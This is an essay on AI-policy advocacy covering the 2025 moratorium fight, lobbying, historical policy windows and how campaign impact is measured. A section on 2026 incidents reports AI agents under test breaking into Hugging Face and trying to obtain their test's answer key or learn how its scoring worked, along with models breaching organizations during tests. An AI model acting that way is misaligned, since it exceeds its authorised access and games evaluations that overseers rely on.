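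Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had passed such a law, was central to the outcome. On 29 June, she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exceptions for child safety and for people's voices and likenesses. But the exceptions would not have covered laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, and critics argued that this would let companies challenge the laws the exceptions were meant to save. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day and offered an amendment to remove the moratorium.

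The Senate adopted her amendment by 99 to 1 before dawn on 1 July. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it, and even Cruz voted for it. The total exaggerates how many senators opposed the moratorium. With 47 Democrats against the moratorium, four Republicans were enough to remove it. Once its defeat was certain, its supporters had little reason to cast an unpopular vote for it.

In November, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said Republicans were considering adding a ban on state AI laws to the annual defense bill, and Trump urged them to do so. Common Dreams (2025) reports that the consumer group Public Citizen called the renewed push "highly inappropriate" and pointed to opposition from both parties, social conservatives, parents' groups and medical professionals.

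By early December, House Republicans had backed away from the proposal. Senate Majority Leader John Thune called it controversial and said the White House was looking for a version that preserved states' rights, according to Fox News. Congress then passed the defense bill without the proposal.

The opponents had very different reasons and wanted different things from Congress.

| Opponent | Main concern | What they wanted from Congress |
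|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI chatbots and children | A national standard, starting with a ban on chatbots for minors |
| Marsha Blackburn, Republican senator | Children, consumers, creators and conservatives | A federal law protecting those groups |
| Ron Johnson, Republican senator | Congress often gets complex problems wrong, and AI experts have vested interests | Fewer laws |
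| Frank Pallone, Democratic representative | States would lose power while Congress had passed no similar law | Freedom for states to protect residents |
| Public Citizen | Loss of civil rights and consumer protections | A federal minimum that states could exceed |

The moratorium's opponents could all reject it without agreeing on anything else. A bill to audit frontier developers would divide them. Johnson might object to any new federal duty, Hawley might want stronger protection for children, and Public Citizen would ask how the bill would affect state laws. Their victory is therefore poor evidence that Congress is ready to pass frontier AI rules.

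### Why blocking is easier than passing

A bill must pass every stage of the legislative process, so its opponents need to stop it only once. Suppose a bill faces five stages and has an independent 80 percent chance of passing each. Its overall chance of becoming law is about 33 percent. A campaign that makes one stage certain raises the overall chance to 41 percent, while opponents who cut the chance at one stage to 40 percent reduce the overall chance to 16 percent.

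The moratorium's opponents also benefited because it was part of a much larger bill. Republican leaders cared more about passing tax cuts or military spending than about keeping the AI provision. If the moratorium had been a separate bill, its sponsors could have kept bargaining, but it would have needed 60 votes in the Senate.

After a measure fails in Congress, a president can pursue some of its aims through executive action. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also sought to withhold some broadband funds from states with AI laws the administration considered too burdensome. The order could not repeal those laws, but it let the administration pursue part of the moratorium's aim without a vote in Congress.

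The next frontier AI bill will need a coalition whose members agree early on a few provisions and on what each member would do if Congress weakened those provisions. They can have different reasons for supporting the bill. For example, a child-safety group might accept a bill that covers only catastrophic risk as long as states keep their power to regulate chatbots. If the bill later drops that condition, the sponsor should expect the group to leave. Lori Trahan attacked the defense bill proposal in November 2025, but within seven months she had accepted a narrower preemption clause in return for federal safety duties. Her two positions were consistent because she had objected to removing state protections with nothing to replace them.

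A coalition's most valuable members are often the unexpected ones. Lau and colleagues report that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, supports mandatory incident reports, liability rules and government power to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models. A Republican who expects such demands from consumer advocates may find them harder to dismiss when they come from business leaders.

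A health care experiment offers some support for this. Magee describes a study in which Adam Berinsky showed people a false rumor about "death panels" in the Affordable Care Act, which reduced support for the law from 51 to 42 percent. Support recovered to 48 percent when a Republican corrected the rumor, but fell to 37 percent when a Democrat did. The participants were members of the public, and legislators may be less influenced by who delivers a correction.

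### Lobbying and election spending

AI companies have rapidly increased their lobbying. Anthropic spent more than twice as much on federal lobbying in the first quarter of 2026 as in all of 2024, when it spent about $720,000. OpenAI spent about $1.8 million in 2024. Meta spent more than $24 million that year, but its total covers social media, privacy and taxes as well as AI.

These sums do not measure the companies' influence. *Writing your representatives* cites the book *Lobbying and Policy Change*, which found that neither lobbying nor campaign spending predicted which side won. The book suggests that opposing groups' spending might cancel out, or that alliances between rich and poor groups might hide the effect of spending. Experiments by Camp and colleagues also found no effect from lobbyists' information. But money can buy things those experiments did not test, such as years of regular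 contact, and donors get easier access to senior people in congressional offices.

Election spending can affect legislators who never meet a lobbyist. American super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and other technology investors launched one called Leading the Future with more than $100 million in commitments. It had raised about $125 million by the end of the year. It supports candidates from both parties who favor a single national approach to AI over separate state laws. Meta set up its own super PACs to support candidates for state office.

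Supporters of regulation responded with a smaller network called Public First. Two former representatives, Republican Chris Stewart and Democrat Brad Carson, announced it in November 2025 and hoped to raise $50 million. Carson also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy arm. The money offered some protection to candidates who favor AI rules, but it also gave skeptics a new reason to suspect that one large developer was paying for rules that would hurt its rivals.

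Leading the Future's first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. Some of the advertisements against him were not about AI regulation but about his past work at Palantir, a data company that works for immigration authorities. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, had donated to the super PAC. Bores used the attacks in his campaign and said he was simply passing the group's threats on to his constituents.

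Bores' race is a poor test of whether the money works. The seat attracted several well-known Democrats, including Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, so the vote depended on much besides AI. The wider election results don't measure the super PAC's success either, because it backed both Democrats and Republicans. Complete spending totals for 2026 will not be public until the groups file their year-end reports, due on 31 January 2027.

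The spending may matter most as a warning to other legislators. Leading the Future borrowed its approach from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies, and the two share a strategist, Josh Vlasto. In 2024, Fairshake spent about $10 million against Representative Katie Porter in California's Senate primary, mostly on advertisements that did not mention cryptocurrency. Porter lost, but she had already been trailing Adam Schiff. Even a legislator who doubts that the advertisements decided the race could hesitate to sponsor a bill if it meant risking similar ones.

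An advocate can help a nervous legislator by finding cosponsors from both parties, so that no single member is an easy target, and by showing her a district poll that includes the attack she fears. The advocate should keep campaign money out of the conversation, because offering a contribution in exchange for an official act is a crime, and even a vague hint of such an offer could end the relationship with the office.

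### Access to ministers in Britain

British election law limits campaign spending much more tightly, so access to ministers is a more useful measure of the industry's position there. The comparison that lgonza co-wrote counted meetings about AI in official disclosures from the last quarter of 2024 through the last quarter of 2025. It found at least 530 across government, including 314 at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy. At that department, industry voices outnumbered non-industry voices by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind accounted for 37, compared with 28 for all non-industry voices.

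The ratio measures access, not influence. Ministers are supposed to meet companies, and many of the meetings may have concerned investment or public services rather than safety rules. The disclosures also omit most contacts with special advisers, informal conversations and meetings with backbenchers, whom ControlAI mainly targeted. Including those could make the imbalance larger or smaller.

The figures don't add up either. With 28 non-industry voices, a ratio of 8.7 to 1 implies about 244 industry voices and 272 in total, 42 fewer than the 314 meetings. Some meetings may have fallen into neither category. A campaign using the ratio should publish how it classified each meeting so that a minister's office can check the count.

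A British campaigner can still use the disclosures to prepare a request. If a minister has met a developer several times about a proposed rule but has not met an independent researcher who has tested the developer's models, the campaigner can ask the minister to meet that researcher once. This request is specific, and the campaigner doesn't have to prove that the developer's meetings changed policy.

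## Choosing the moment: earlier campaigns and the AI incidents of 2026

The same proposal can stall for years and then pass within months. Congress argued for about 14 years over who should pay for oil spills, largely because the House and Senate disagreed about whether a federal law should preempt stricter state ones. In March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Seventeen months later, President George H. W. Bush signed the Oil Pollution Act, which let states keep their stricter laws.

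### Problems, proposals and politics

The political scientist John Kingdon tried to explain such sudden changes in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which draws on 247 interviews with people in and around the federal government. He describes three processes that mostly run separately: people notice problems, specialists work on proposals, and politics changes through elections, public mood and turnover in office. A law becomes likely when the three coincide, a moment Kingdon calls a policy window.

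Windows are often short because attention fades, an important official leaves, or legislators feel a hearing has dealt with the matter. Few people can draft a workable bill and recruit supporters in that time, so successful advocates usually take a proposal they already have and present it as a solution to the problem people have just noticed.

Kingdon's theory is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. Anyone who studies a law that passed can find a problem, a proposal and favorable politics, but the theory gives no way to calculate whether next month's incident will be enough to get a bill passed.

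Windows can open after a focusing event, which is a sudden, visible harm or near miss that brings a problem to legislators' attention. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that they affected Congress differently. Earthquakes led to more discussion of how to prevent damage than hurricanes did, partly because seismologists and engineers were already organized and had proposals to offer. Kingdon likewise found that a crisis rarely puts a subject on the agenda by itself. It usually has to confirm a worry people already had, or resemble other recent events.

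### Drug testing after thalidomide

In December 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat, opened hearings on drug prices. His 1961 bill would have limited drug patents and required companies to prove that new drugs worked. The existing law, from 1938, required evidence only of safety. The American Medical Association objected that doctors should judge whether a drug worked, and the industry fought the patent limits. In June 1962, administration officials and Senate aides met company representatives without Kefauver and agreed on a much weaker text.

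On 15 July, the Washington Post reported that Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Thousands of women who took it early in pregnancy had given birth to babies with missing or shortened limbs. Kefauver's staff had steered the reporter, Morton Mintz, to the story. President Kennedy then backed a stronger bill. The Senate passed it 78 to 0 in August, and Kennedy signed it in October.

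The new law required proof that drugs were effective, which was a poor match for the disaster. Thalidomide worked well as a sedative, and Kelsey had kept it off the market under the old safety rule. Kefauver had proposed the effectiveness requirement to solve a different problem, but it was ready when the public wanted Congress to act. His proposed patent limits, which had powerful opponents and nothing to do with birth defects, were left out of the law.

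Daniel Carpenter's history of the FDA, *Reputation and Power* (2010), makes the change look less sudden by showing that FDA reviewers had already begun to consider effectiveness in the 1950s. Skeptics of regulation can also cite the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued in 1973 that the law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching patients. Other researchers replied that the decline began before 1962 and also occurred in other countries.

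### Soviet nuclear weapons in 1991

After hard-liners failed to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, Representative Les Aspin and Senator Sam Nunn proposed spending up to $1 billion of the defense budget to help the Soviet Union. Many members of Congress doubted that American voters would accept foreign aid during a recession. A Pennsylvania Senate race that November seemed to confirm their doubts, because the winner had campaigned on domestic problems. Nunn and Aspin withdrew the proposal on 13 November.

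Ashton Carter, a physicist at Harvard, and his colleagues had just finished a study of what might happen to the Soviet nuclear arsenal if the country broke up. On 19 November, Carter presented it to Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican. Two days later, the two senators invited 16 colleagues to breakfast to hear Carter. On 25 November, the Senate voted 86 to 8 to let the president spend $500 million of existing defense money, mainly on helping the Soviets secure and destroy weapons. Bush signed the final version in December.

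Accounts by participants, and a 2010 National Defense University history by Paul Bernstein and Jason Wood, give the briefings much of the credit. They probably helped, since the vote came only twelve days after the first proposal collapsed. But Nunn and Lugar had also halved the sum and changed the proposal from general aid to a program against a military threat. The Soviet Union was breaking up that month, and senators could read about it in the newspapers. The briefings were not randomly assigned, so it is impossible to know how many of the 86 senators would have voted for the new text without Carter.

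### Recombinant DNA

In the 1970s, biologists learned to combine DNA from different species, and some worried that an altered bacterium could escape and spread disease. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued safety guidelines in June 1976, but these bound only researchers with federal funding. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily stopped some experiments at Harvard and MIT. In 1977, members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills, including one by Senator Edward Kennedy that would have created a national commission to regulate the research.

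This time, many legislators wanted rules and many scientists became skeptical of them. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist who had urged caution, wrote to the NIH in April 1977 that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was safer than he had thought. Participants at a June workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that researchers were very unlikely to turn the strain into an epidemic germ. Scientific societies took these findings to Congress. Kennedy stopped supporting his own bill in September, and Congress passed nothing in 1977 or 1978. The NIH then loosened its guidelines.

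The skeptics seem to have been right about the main danger, because nobody has since traced an epidemic to this kind of research. However, the historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that scientists overstated the Falmouth findings. The workshop mainly considered one strain of one bacterium, and the scientists who cited it had an interest in avoiding regulation.

Congress could also leave the matter alone with less risk than it can leave frontier AI alone. The NIH funded much of the research and could withdraw money from a laboratory that broke its guidelines, but no agency pays for most of the work at Anthropic or OpenAI. Biologists could also test whether the strain survived outside the laboratory. Still, further research on AI could make a bill unnecessary too.

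### The Big Ask

Friends of the Earth's letter-writing campaign, the Big Ask, began in May 2005 and sought a law making British governments cut greenhouse gas emissions every year. Three senior MPs from the Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat parties had already presented its bill that April. Ministers accepted the science but doubted that binding yearly targets would work, because one cold winter can raise emissions.

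The campaign asked supporters to get their MPs to sign a motion calling for the bill, and 412 of the 646 MPs signed. David Cameron, who became Conservative leader in December 2005 and wanted to modernize his party's image, endorsed the idea in September 2006. The Labour government now risked looking less ambitious than its opponents. It announced a climate bill that November, two weeks after an official review by the economist Nicholas Stern had warned of the cost of inaction. Bryony Worthington, a Friends of the Earth campaigner, moved to the environment department and helped write the government's version.

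The Commons passed the Climate Change Bill by 463 votes to 3 at its final reading in October 2008, according to Hansard. The act replaced the yearly targets with five-year carbon budgets, which answered the ministers' objection. One of the few opponents, the Conservative MP Peter Lilley, complained that, by the government's own assessment, the costs could exceed the benefits. The consensus had ended by October 2025, when Conservative leader Kemi Badenoch promised to repeal the act.

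No single disaster created this opportunity. In a 2018 article, Neil Carter and Mike Childs credit the campaign with using competition between the parties, but Childs worked for Friends of the Earth, so he was partly assessing his own organization.

### Famous successes are a biased sample

People remember and write books about campaigns that produced a law. Suppose 100 campaigns have a drafted bill, a trusted sponsor and a vivid hazard, and ten succeed. Another 100 have none of these advantages, and five succeed. A historian who studied only the 15 successes would find that two-thirds of them had all three advantages, even though 90 of the 100 campaigns that had them failed.

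The April 2013 Senate vote on background checks for gun buyers is one such failure. Four months earlier, a gunman had killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. The sponsors, Democrat Joe Manchin and Republican Pat Toomey, both had strong records on gun rights, and polls put support for wider checks at around 90 percent. The Senate voted 54 to 46 in favor, six votes short of the 60 the measure needed.

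### The Hugging Face intrusion and the July bills

Washington was already paying more attention to frontier AI before the summer of 2026. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) calls that month's increase in federal oversight unprecedented. It included the voluntary testing order and the export controls on Anthropic, which the administration lifted by the end of June. Obernolte and Trahan also released their draft that month.

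Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat* (Detrow and Brumfiel, 2026) describes more than a thousand agents that organized themselves, more or less elected a leader and tried to steal the answer key to their test. METR, a nonprofit that studies frontier models, investigated and in August gave a slightly different motive, finding that the agents mainly seemed to want to learn how the test's scoring worked. A well-read staffer is likely to correct an advocate who says the agents were simply after the answer key.

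More disclosures followed. On 30 July, Anthropic reported that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

House members introduced both the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, three days after OpenAI's discovery. The intrusion cannot explain most of the FRONTIER Act, because the June draft already contained its safety plans, audits and incident reports. *'AI 대부' 힌턴 "안전장치 안 만들면 아마 1년 내 통제력 상실* (2026), from the Korean broadcaster SBS, describes the AI Kill Switch Act as a response to the intrusion, although the bill's sponsors had very little time to write it from scratch.

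The intrusion had a clearer effect on what members proposed next. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, wanted to add rules on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act and asked for a markup in September. On 9 September, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican Mike Lawler announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents. WLRN reports that they cited Hugging Face as their example.

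### The September warnings

The largest surge of public attention came almost two months after the intrusion. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios. On 12 September, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. AI-related stocks fell around the world the following Monday.

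In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a safety bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that unnamed sources told Semafor that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the motive. That is direct evidence of influence, but the sources may have had their own reasons for saying so. The senators were revising a bill that Thune and Klobuchar had introduced in 2023, so the resignation at most revived an old proposal.

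Their draft would have let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions, and send government auditors to test products. It would also have stopped states from enforcing some of their own AI laws, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Thune told reporters that Congress could set guardrails without harming the American lead in AI.

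The executives agreed about the danger, but this did not lead to agreement about the remedy. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI favored the Senate talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, both warned about AI at a Washington conference on 15 September. *Sanders, Bannon warn of AI dangers in rare left-right alignment*, in The Straits Times, reports that Sanders wanted a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from chips, laboratories and American investors.

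President Trump answered that existing powers were enough to regulate and prosecute technology companies. Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress should not rush and called on the companies to slow down if they thought it necessary. According to Deutschlandfunk's *US-Justizminister Blanche sieht politische Motive hinter Warnungen vor KI-Risiken* (2026), Todd Blanche, who heads the Justice Department, said the timing of Democrats' warnings showed that they were trying to influence the elections.

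Blanche's suspicion is partly reasonable, because politicians talk more about popular subjects before an election. But it does not explain why Bannon and several company heads gave similar warnings, and a politically convenient warning can still be accurate.

### Congress on 16 September

The House was due to recess at the end of that week until after the elections. On Wednesday 16 September, 107 House Democrats asked Johnson to cancel the recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards, but he did not. ARI, which Brad Carson leads, published a letter to senators that cited the summer's incidents (ARI, 2026). The signers ranged from Public Citizen to the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies. They wanted binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further.

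That evening, Geoffrey Hinton spoke to reporters after a closed briefing that Sanders had arranged for members of both parties and both chambers. Hinton called the Hugging Face intrusion a "small Chernobyl" and thought Congress had perhaps a year to act. John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came. HuffPost Greece's *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο* (2026) notes that there was no transcript or sworn testimony, so the public knows only what participants chose to tell reporters.

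Kennedy said afterward that even a 1 percent chance of AI endangering humanity would be serious, according to SBS. The briefing cannot have persuaded him to act, because he already had a bill. His AI Emergency Button Act would require a shutdown mechanism in advanced models, and he asked the Senate that day to pass it by unanimous consent. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. In Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul asks whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that checks prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as another delay.

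Paul asked about scope, and a sponsor can answer with a definition. Most medical software is exempt if the bill covers only frontier models. If the wording is broader, he found a flaw that a committee markup might have caught.

On the same day, the House acted quickly on a less divisive AI issue, voting 417 to 3 for a bill directing state regulators to consider making large data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need. Voters can see this problem on their electricity bills, and the measure required little of regulators. Senate Democrats then blocked the bill on a 57 to 43 vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026).

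### The recess, the election and the lame-duck session

By 29 September, the Senate talks had stopped. Cruz said there was still no bipartisan agreement, so any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the new Congress. He told Everett and Gold that this frustrated him (*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

That day, Democrat Mark Warner asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill that PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms* (2026) calls the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. The bill would create a safety board in the Commerce Department with power to set binding standards and access to new frontier models 45 days before release. Cruz objected that it gave the board and the department too much authority. He wanted a role for independent judges and a federal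 answer to the patchwork of state laws, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

Trump and the company heads were signing their voluntary accord at the White House at about the same time. Asked why he trusted the companies to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." The signed text was a little more open to legislation and said it might make sense to turn its steps into law "over time". Johnson promised "steady hands at the wheel" but did not promise a bill.

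The next day, Josh Hawley held a Senate hearing on the Hugging Face intrusion and argued that developers should face the same product liability as other manufacturers. Chris Painter, METR's president, asked for more public information about incidents and safeguards. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, according to Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*.

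Waiting for the election suited some supporters of stronger rules. WYSO reported in September that Democrats seemed ready to wait because they expected to control at least one chamber in January. The letter from 107 of them asking for an immediate vote is consistent with this, since they could expect Johnson to refuse.

Congress still had time to pass large bills in the lame-duck session. In early December, it passed a bipartisan rewrite of the country's permitting laws, according to Aspen Public Radio's *Fresh off reelection, Jeff Hurd wants results for district, answers from Nvidia* (2026). But members had been negotiating over permitting for years, while the parties to the frontier AI talks still disagreed about states, courts and the powers of the Commerce Department.

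A scandal then added momentum to a different part of AI policy, the push for chip export limits in the defense bill. Lau and colleagues report that members took much of the wording from four bills already before Congress. This is close to what Kingdon describes. The chip bills were ready, the scandal gave members a reason to return to them, and leaders of both parties supported the effort.

### Attention, positions and law

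Much more happened in public between July and December than in federal law.

| | Before the intrusion | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Debate over the June draft and export controls | Two Senate bills blocked on the floor, a hearing on rogue agents, and AI a leading issue in the exit poll |
| Thune's position | Introduced an AI bill with Klobuchar in 2023 | Had tried to revise it |
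| Hawley's position | Proposed compulsory testing in 2025 | Supports compulsory testing and strict liability |
| Cruz's position | Wrote a version of the 2025 moratorium on state laws | Wants a catastrophic-risk bill that also deals with state laws |
| Trump's position | Voluntary testing | Voluntary audits, with laws possible later |
| Federal law | No frontier AI law | No frontier AI law |

No one in the table clearly went from opposing regulation to supporting it. Thune and Hawley already wanted some regulation. Cruz appears to have moved furthest, from supporting a moratorium on state laws to negotiating federal duties. But the draft he discussed would also have displaced some state laws, so a safety bill may have become his best way to get what he already wanted. Skeptics may have changed their minds in private, which public statements would not show.

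State law did change. LaCasse reported in September that Gavin Newsom had signed two more California AI laws. SB 813 has a state agency designate independent organizations to assess frontier models, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. California legislators had introduced both bills in 2025, before the intrusion, so it did not inspire them, but it may have made it easier for Newsom to sign them.

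The Hugging Face intrusion was one of several causes at work in this period, along with Mythos in April, the approaching elections, Coxon's resignation and anger about data centers. Attention peaked in September rather than in late July or August, when people learned about the intrusion, which suggests that it was not the main cause. The intrusion may still have made Coxon's warning more believable, which would fit Kingdon's view that crises work best when they confirm an existing worry.

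### What carries over from earlier campaigns

A drafted bill is the clearest thing the successful campaigns had in common. Kefauver had been working on his for more than a year, Friends of the Earth had its bill before the campaign began, and Nunn could trim a proposal that had just failed. An AI advocate can do this work in quiet months, including the slow part of getting several offices to agree on the text. The senators who opened talks in September 2026 had an old bill to start from but were still arguing over its main terms when the recess began.

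Skeptics may attend a briefing if they trust its sponsor. Nunn and Lugar came from different parties and had long records on defense, so a senator could attend their breakfast without seeming soft on Moscow. Sanders wants to ban superintelligence and is one of the most left-wing members of the Senate, which may be why nearly all the Republicans stayed away from his briefing. The House's bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus could be a better host, especially since its members plan to investigate the causes of AI incidents and report to Congress while each incident is still in the news.

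Legislators also need to be able to picture the hazard. Thalidomide had injured children, and a loose nuclear warhead needs little explanation. The intrusion is easy to describe, since software broke into another company during a test, but it injured nobody, and most people had never heard of that company. Hinton's comparison with Chernobyl makes the event memorable but is easy to rebut, because that reactor killed people and forced more than 100,000 from their homes. It is safer for an advocate to describe what the agents did and explain which protections failed.

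None of this replaces support from political leaders. John F. Kennedy backed the drug bill after thalidomide, Bush was willing to sign Nunn–Lugar, and Cameron gave Labour a reason to act. In September 2026, President Trump and Speaker Johnson both opposed quick legislation. Johnson loses the speakership in January, but Trump will still be able to veto a bill.

Some openings are predictable, such as the start of a new Congress, the yearly defense bill and the start of most state legislative sessions in January or February. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, will enter the House with his own plan for federal AI rules, according to Crowell & Moring. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that favors mandatory audits, told the Associated Press that she saw "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress". Her job gives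 her a motive to sound hopeful, but the reasons she gave, public interest and pressure from state laws, do not depend on another disaster.

### Laws that fit only the last incident

A law written soon after a shock may address that event and miss the next one. Birkland's later book, *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), discusses aviation security. After a suitcase bomb destroyed a Pan Am jet over Lockerbie, Scotland, in 1988, American officials concentrated on explosives, but the hijackers of 11 September 2001 carried small blades. Regulators then required cockpit doors that nobody could force open from the cabin. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot used such a door to lock out his captain and crashed the plane, killing all 150 people on board.

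The doors may still have prevented more deaths than they caused. But the example supports Cruz's warning against legislating "hastily", and an advocate should treat it as a serious objection. Several proposals from 2026 would do much more about an escape like the one in July than about other hazards, as the table shows. Its judgments are based on how each measure works, not on any trial.

| Measure | Agents break out during a company's internal test | Someone uses a released model to help make a weapon |
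|---|---|---|
| Containment rules | Address it directly | Do little |
| Kill switch | Limits the damage once someone notices | Cannot take back advice already given |
| Government access 45 days before release | May come too late | Could reveal the ability in time |
| Incident reports | Warn other developers afterward | Warn others if the developer finds out |
| Independent audits | Could find weak test security | Could find weak safeguards against misuse |

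Before using an incident to promote a bill, a sponsor can ask an engineer whether the bill would have prevented it, limited it or only made it public. If the answer is none of these, the sponsor should say that the incident shows why the subject matters but that the bill deals with a different part of that subject. Kefauver's supporters could have said the same about thalidomide.

The text can also allow for incidents that its drafters don't foresee. A duty to report any loss of control that causes serious harm will stay useful longer than a list of the techniques that OpenAI's agents used in July, and an agency can update technical standards faster than Congress can amend a statute. This flexibility gives officials more discretion, which is what Cruz disliked about Warner's bill. One compromise is to keep the agency's powers narrow and require Congress to review them after two or three years,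 when members will know more and the last incident will no longer be recent.

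## Judging whether persuasion worked

Campaigns tend to report what they can count most easily, such as meetings, events and publications. Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, distinguishes these from outcomes, such as a bill becoming law. His *AI governance work needs much better monitoring* (2026) describes a grantee that presented its 20 policy recommendations as a success. When pressed, the grantee said only a fifth had taken effect, even in part.

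Counting laws passed instead of meetings held is still an imperfect measure of persuasion, because a bill can pass for reasons unrelated to the campaign. An evaluator has to show that something changed and that it would not have changed without the campaign.

### From a meeting to an enforced law

| Outcome | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting held | The office is willing to listen | Offices also meet groups they disagree with |
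| Public statement | The legislator accepts a public link to the position | Broad wording commits her to no particular rule |
| Cosponsorship | She supports a specific text | She may have agreed with it already |
| Committee vote | She will help a bill advance | Some members advance bills they would later oppose |
| Floor vote | Her formal position | Party pressure or a foregone result can decide it |
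| Enactment | A majority accepted the final text | Other causes may explain it, and amendments may have removed the main duties |
| Enforcement | The government makes developers comply | An absence of fines could mean good compliance or no checking |

Early outcomes such as statements and cosponsorships happen often enough to compare groups of legislators, but most never lead to a law. Later outcomes matter more, but a campaign may see only one new law in a decade. Recording how far each legislator gets is therefore useful. For example, a member who signs a statement but refuses to cosponsor the bill may have found a problem with the text.

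Some good results don't appear in the table. A skeptic may quietly let a markup go ahead, or point out a flaw that the sponsor then fixes. A briefing can also leave a legislator opposed for a better reason. When Zelizer briefed legislators on a badly drafted bill, support for it seems to have fallen, and a campaign that counted only new supporters would have recorded this as a failure. As an extra check, a campaign can ask an aide, a month after the briefing, which companies the bill covers and what they would have to do.

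### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

By mid-May 2025, about one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had briefed had signed ControlAI's statement. A year later, ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings and had 125 signatories. It reported that 48.5 percent of the lawmakers it met later signed. According to lgonza, 93 of the signatories sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in devolved legislatures.

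ControlAI did its own counting, and lgonza and a co-author took the numbers from its impact report, website and staff. They belong to a volunteer group with close ties to ControlAI, and they let ControlAI comment on their draft. They declared this conflict of interest and asked readers for criticism, but they concluded that donors should give ControlAI more money. Outsiders can check public signatures, but it is much harder for them to check how many lawmakers ControlAI invited, how many it met and how many refused to sign.

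The rise from a third to almost a half does not show that the briefings improved. The later rate excludes lawmakers who supported the campaign before their meeting, while the earlier one includes everyone García Martínez met. Some people who heard the pitch in spring 2025 may have signed months later, and signing became less risky as more colleagues signed.

The totals are also hard to reconcile. If each of 160 meetings involved one new lawmaker, a 48.5 percent rate would produce about 78 signatures, leaving 47 unexplained. Some lawmakers signed by email or just before a meeting began, and some meetings may have included several people, but the published figures don't include a breakdown.

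A larger problem is that the campaign had no control group. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 lawmakers would sign the statement if asked, and the other 800 never would. If half of the first group and an eighth of the second accept a meeting, the campaign will meet 100 lawmakers from each group. It will then report a 50 percent success rate without having changed anyone's mind, though finding 100 hidden supporters would still be useful.

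lgonza compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and places its recruitment speed at or near the top. That ranking counts peers and members of devolved legislatures. The table compares ControlAI with three of the eight on MPs alone, using the same source's figures.

| Campaign | MPs who signed | Months | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | About 46 | 16 | 2.9 | About 3 |
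| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 192 | About 66 | 2.9 | 1 to 2 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | About 12 | 7.3 | 3 to 5 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 42 | 9.8 | 10 to 20 |

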